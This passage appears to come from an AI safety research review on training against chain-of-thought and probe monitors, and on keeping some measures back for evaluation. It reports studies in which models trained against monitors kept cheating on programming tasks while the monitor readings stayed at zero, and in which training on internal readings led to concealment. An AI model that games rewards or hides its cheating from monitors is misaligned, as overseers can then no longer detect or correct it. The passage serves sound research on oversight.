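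*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that developers should decide which measures to train on and which to save for evaluation. Arike (2026), in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, adds that the saved measures should be uncorrelated with the others, which is difficult to verify. Probes have an advantage here because developers can fit them to different data or layers and retrain them later. Other work has found that training on internal readings can lead to either honesty or concealment, depending on the setup.

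At least one of the saved measures should examine behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating, and penalised high scores on a monitor. In some runs the monitor was an activation probe, and its score was already at its minimum at the first recorded step. Other monitors measured how early a model settled on its answer. The median score on these was zero at the end of every run, yet some models cheated in a small share of cases and others in nearly all.
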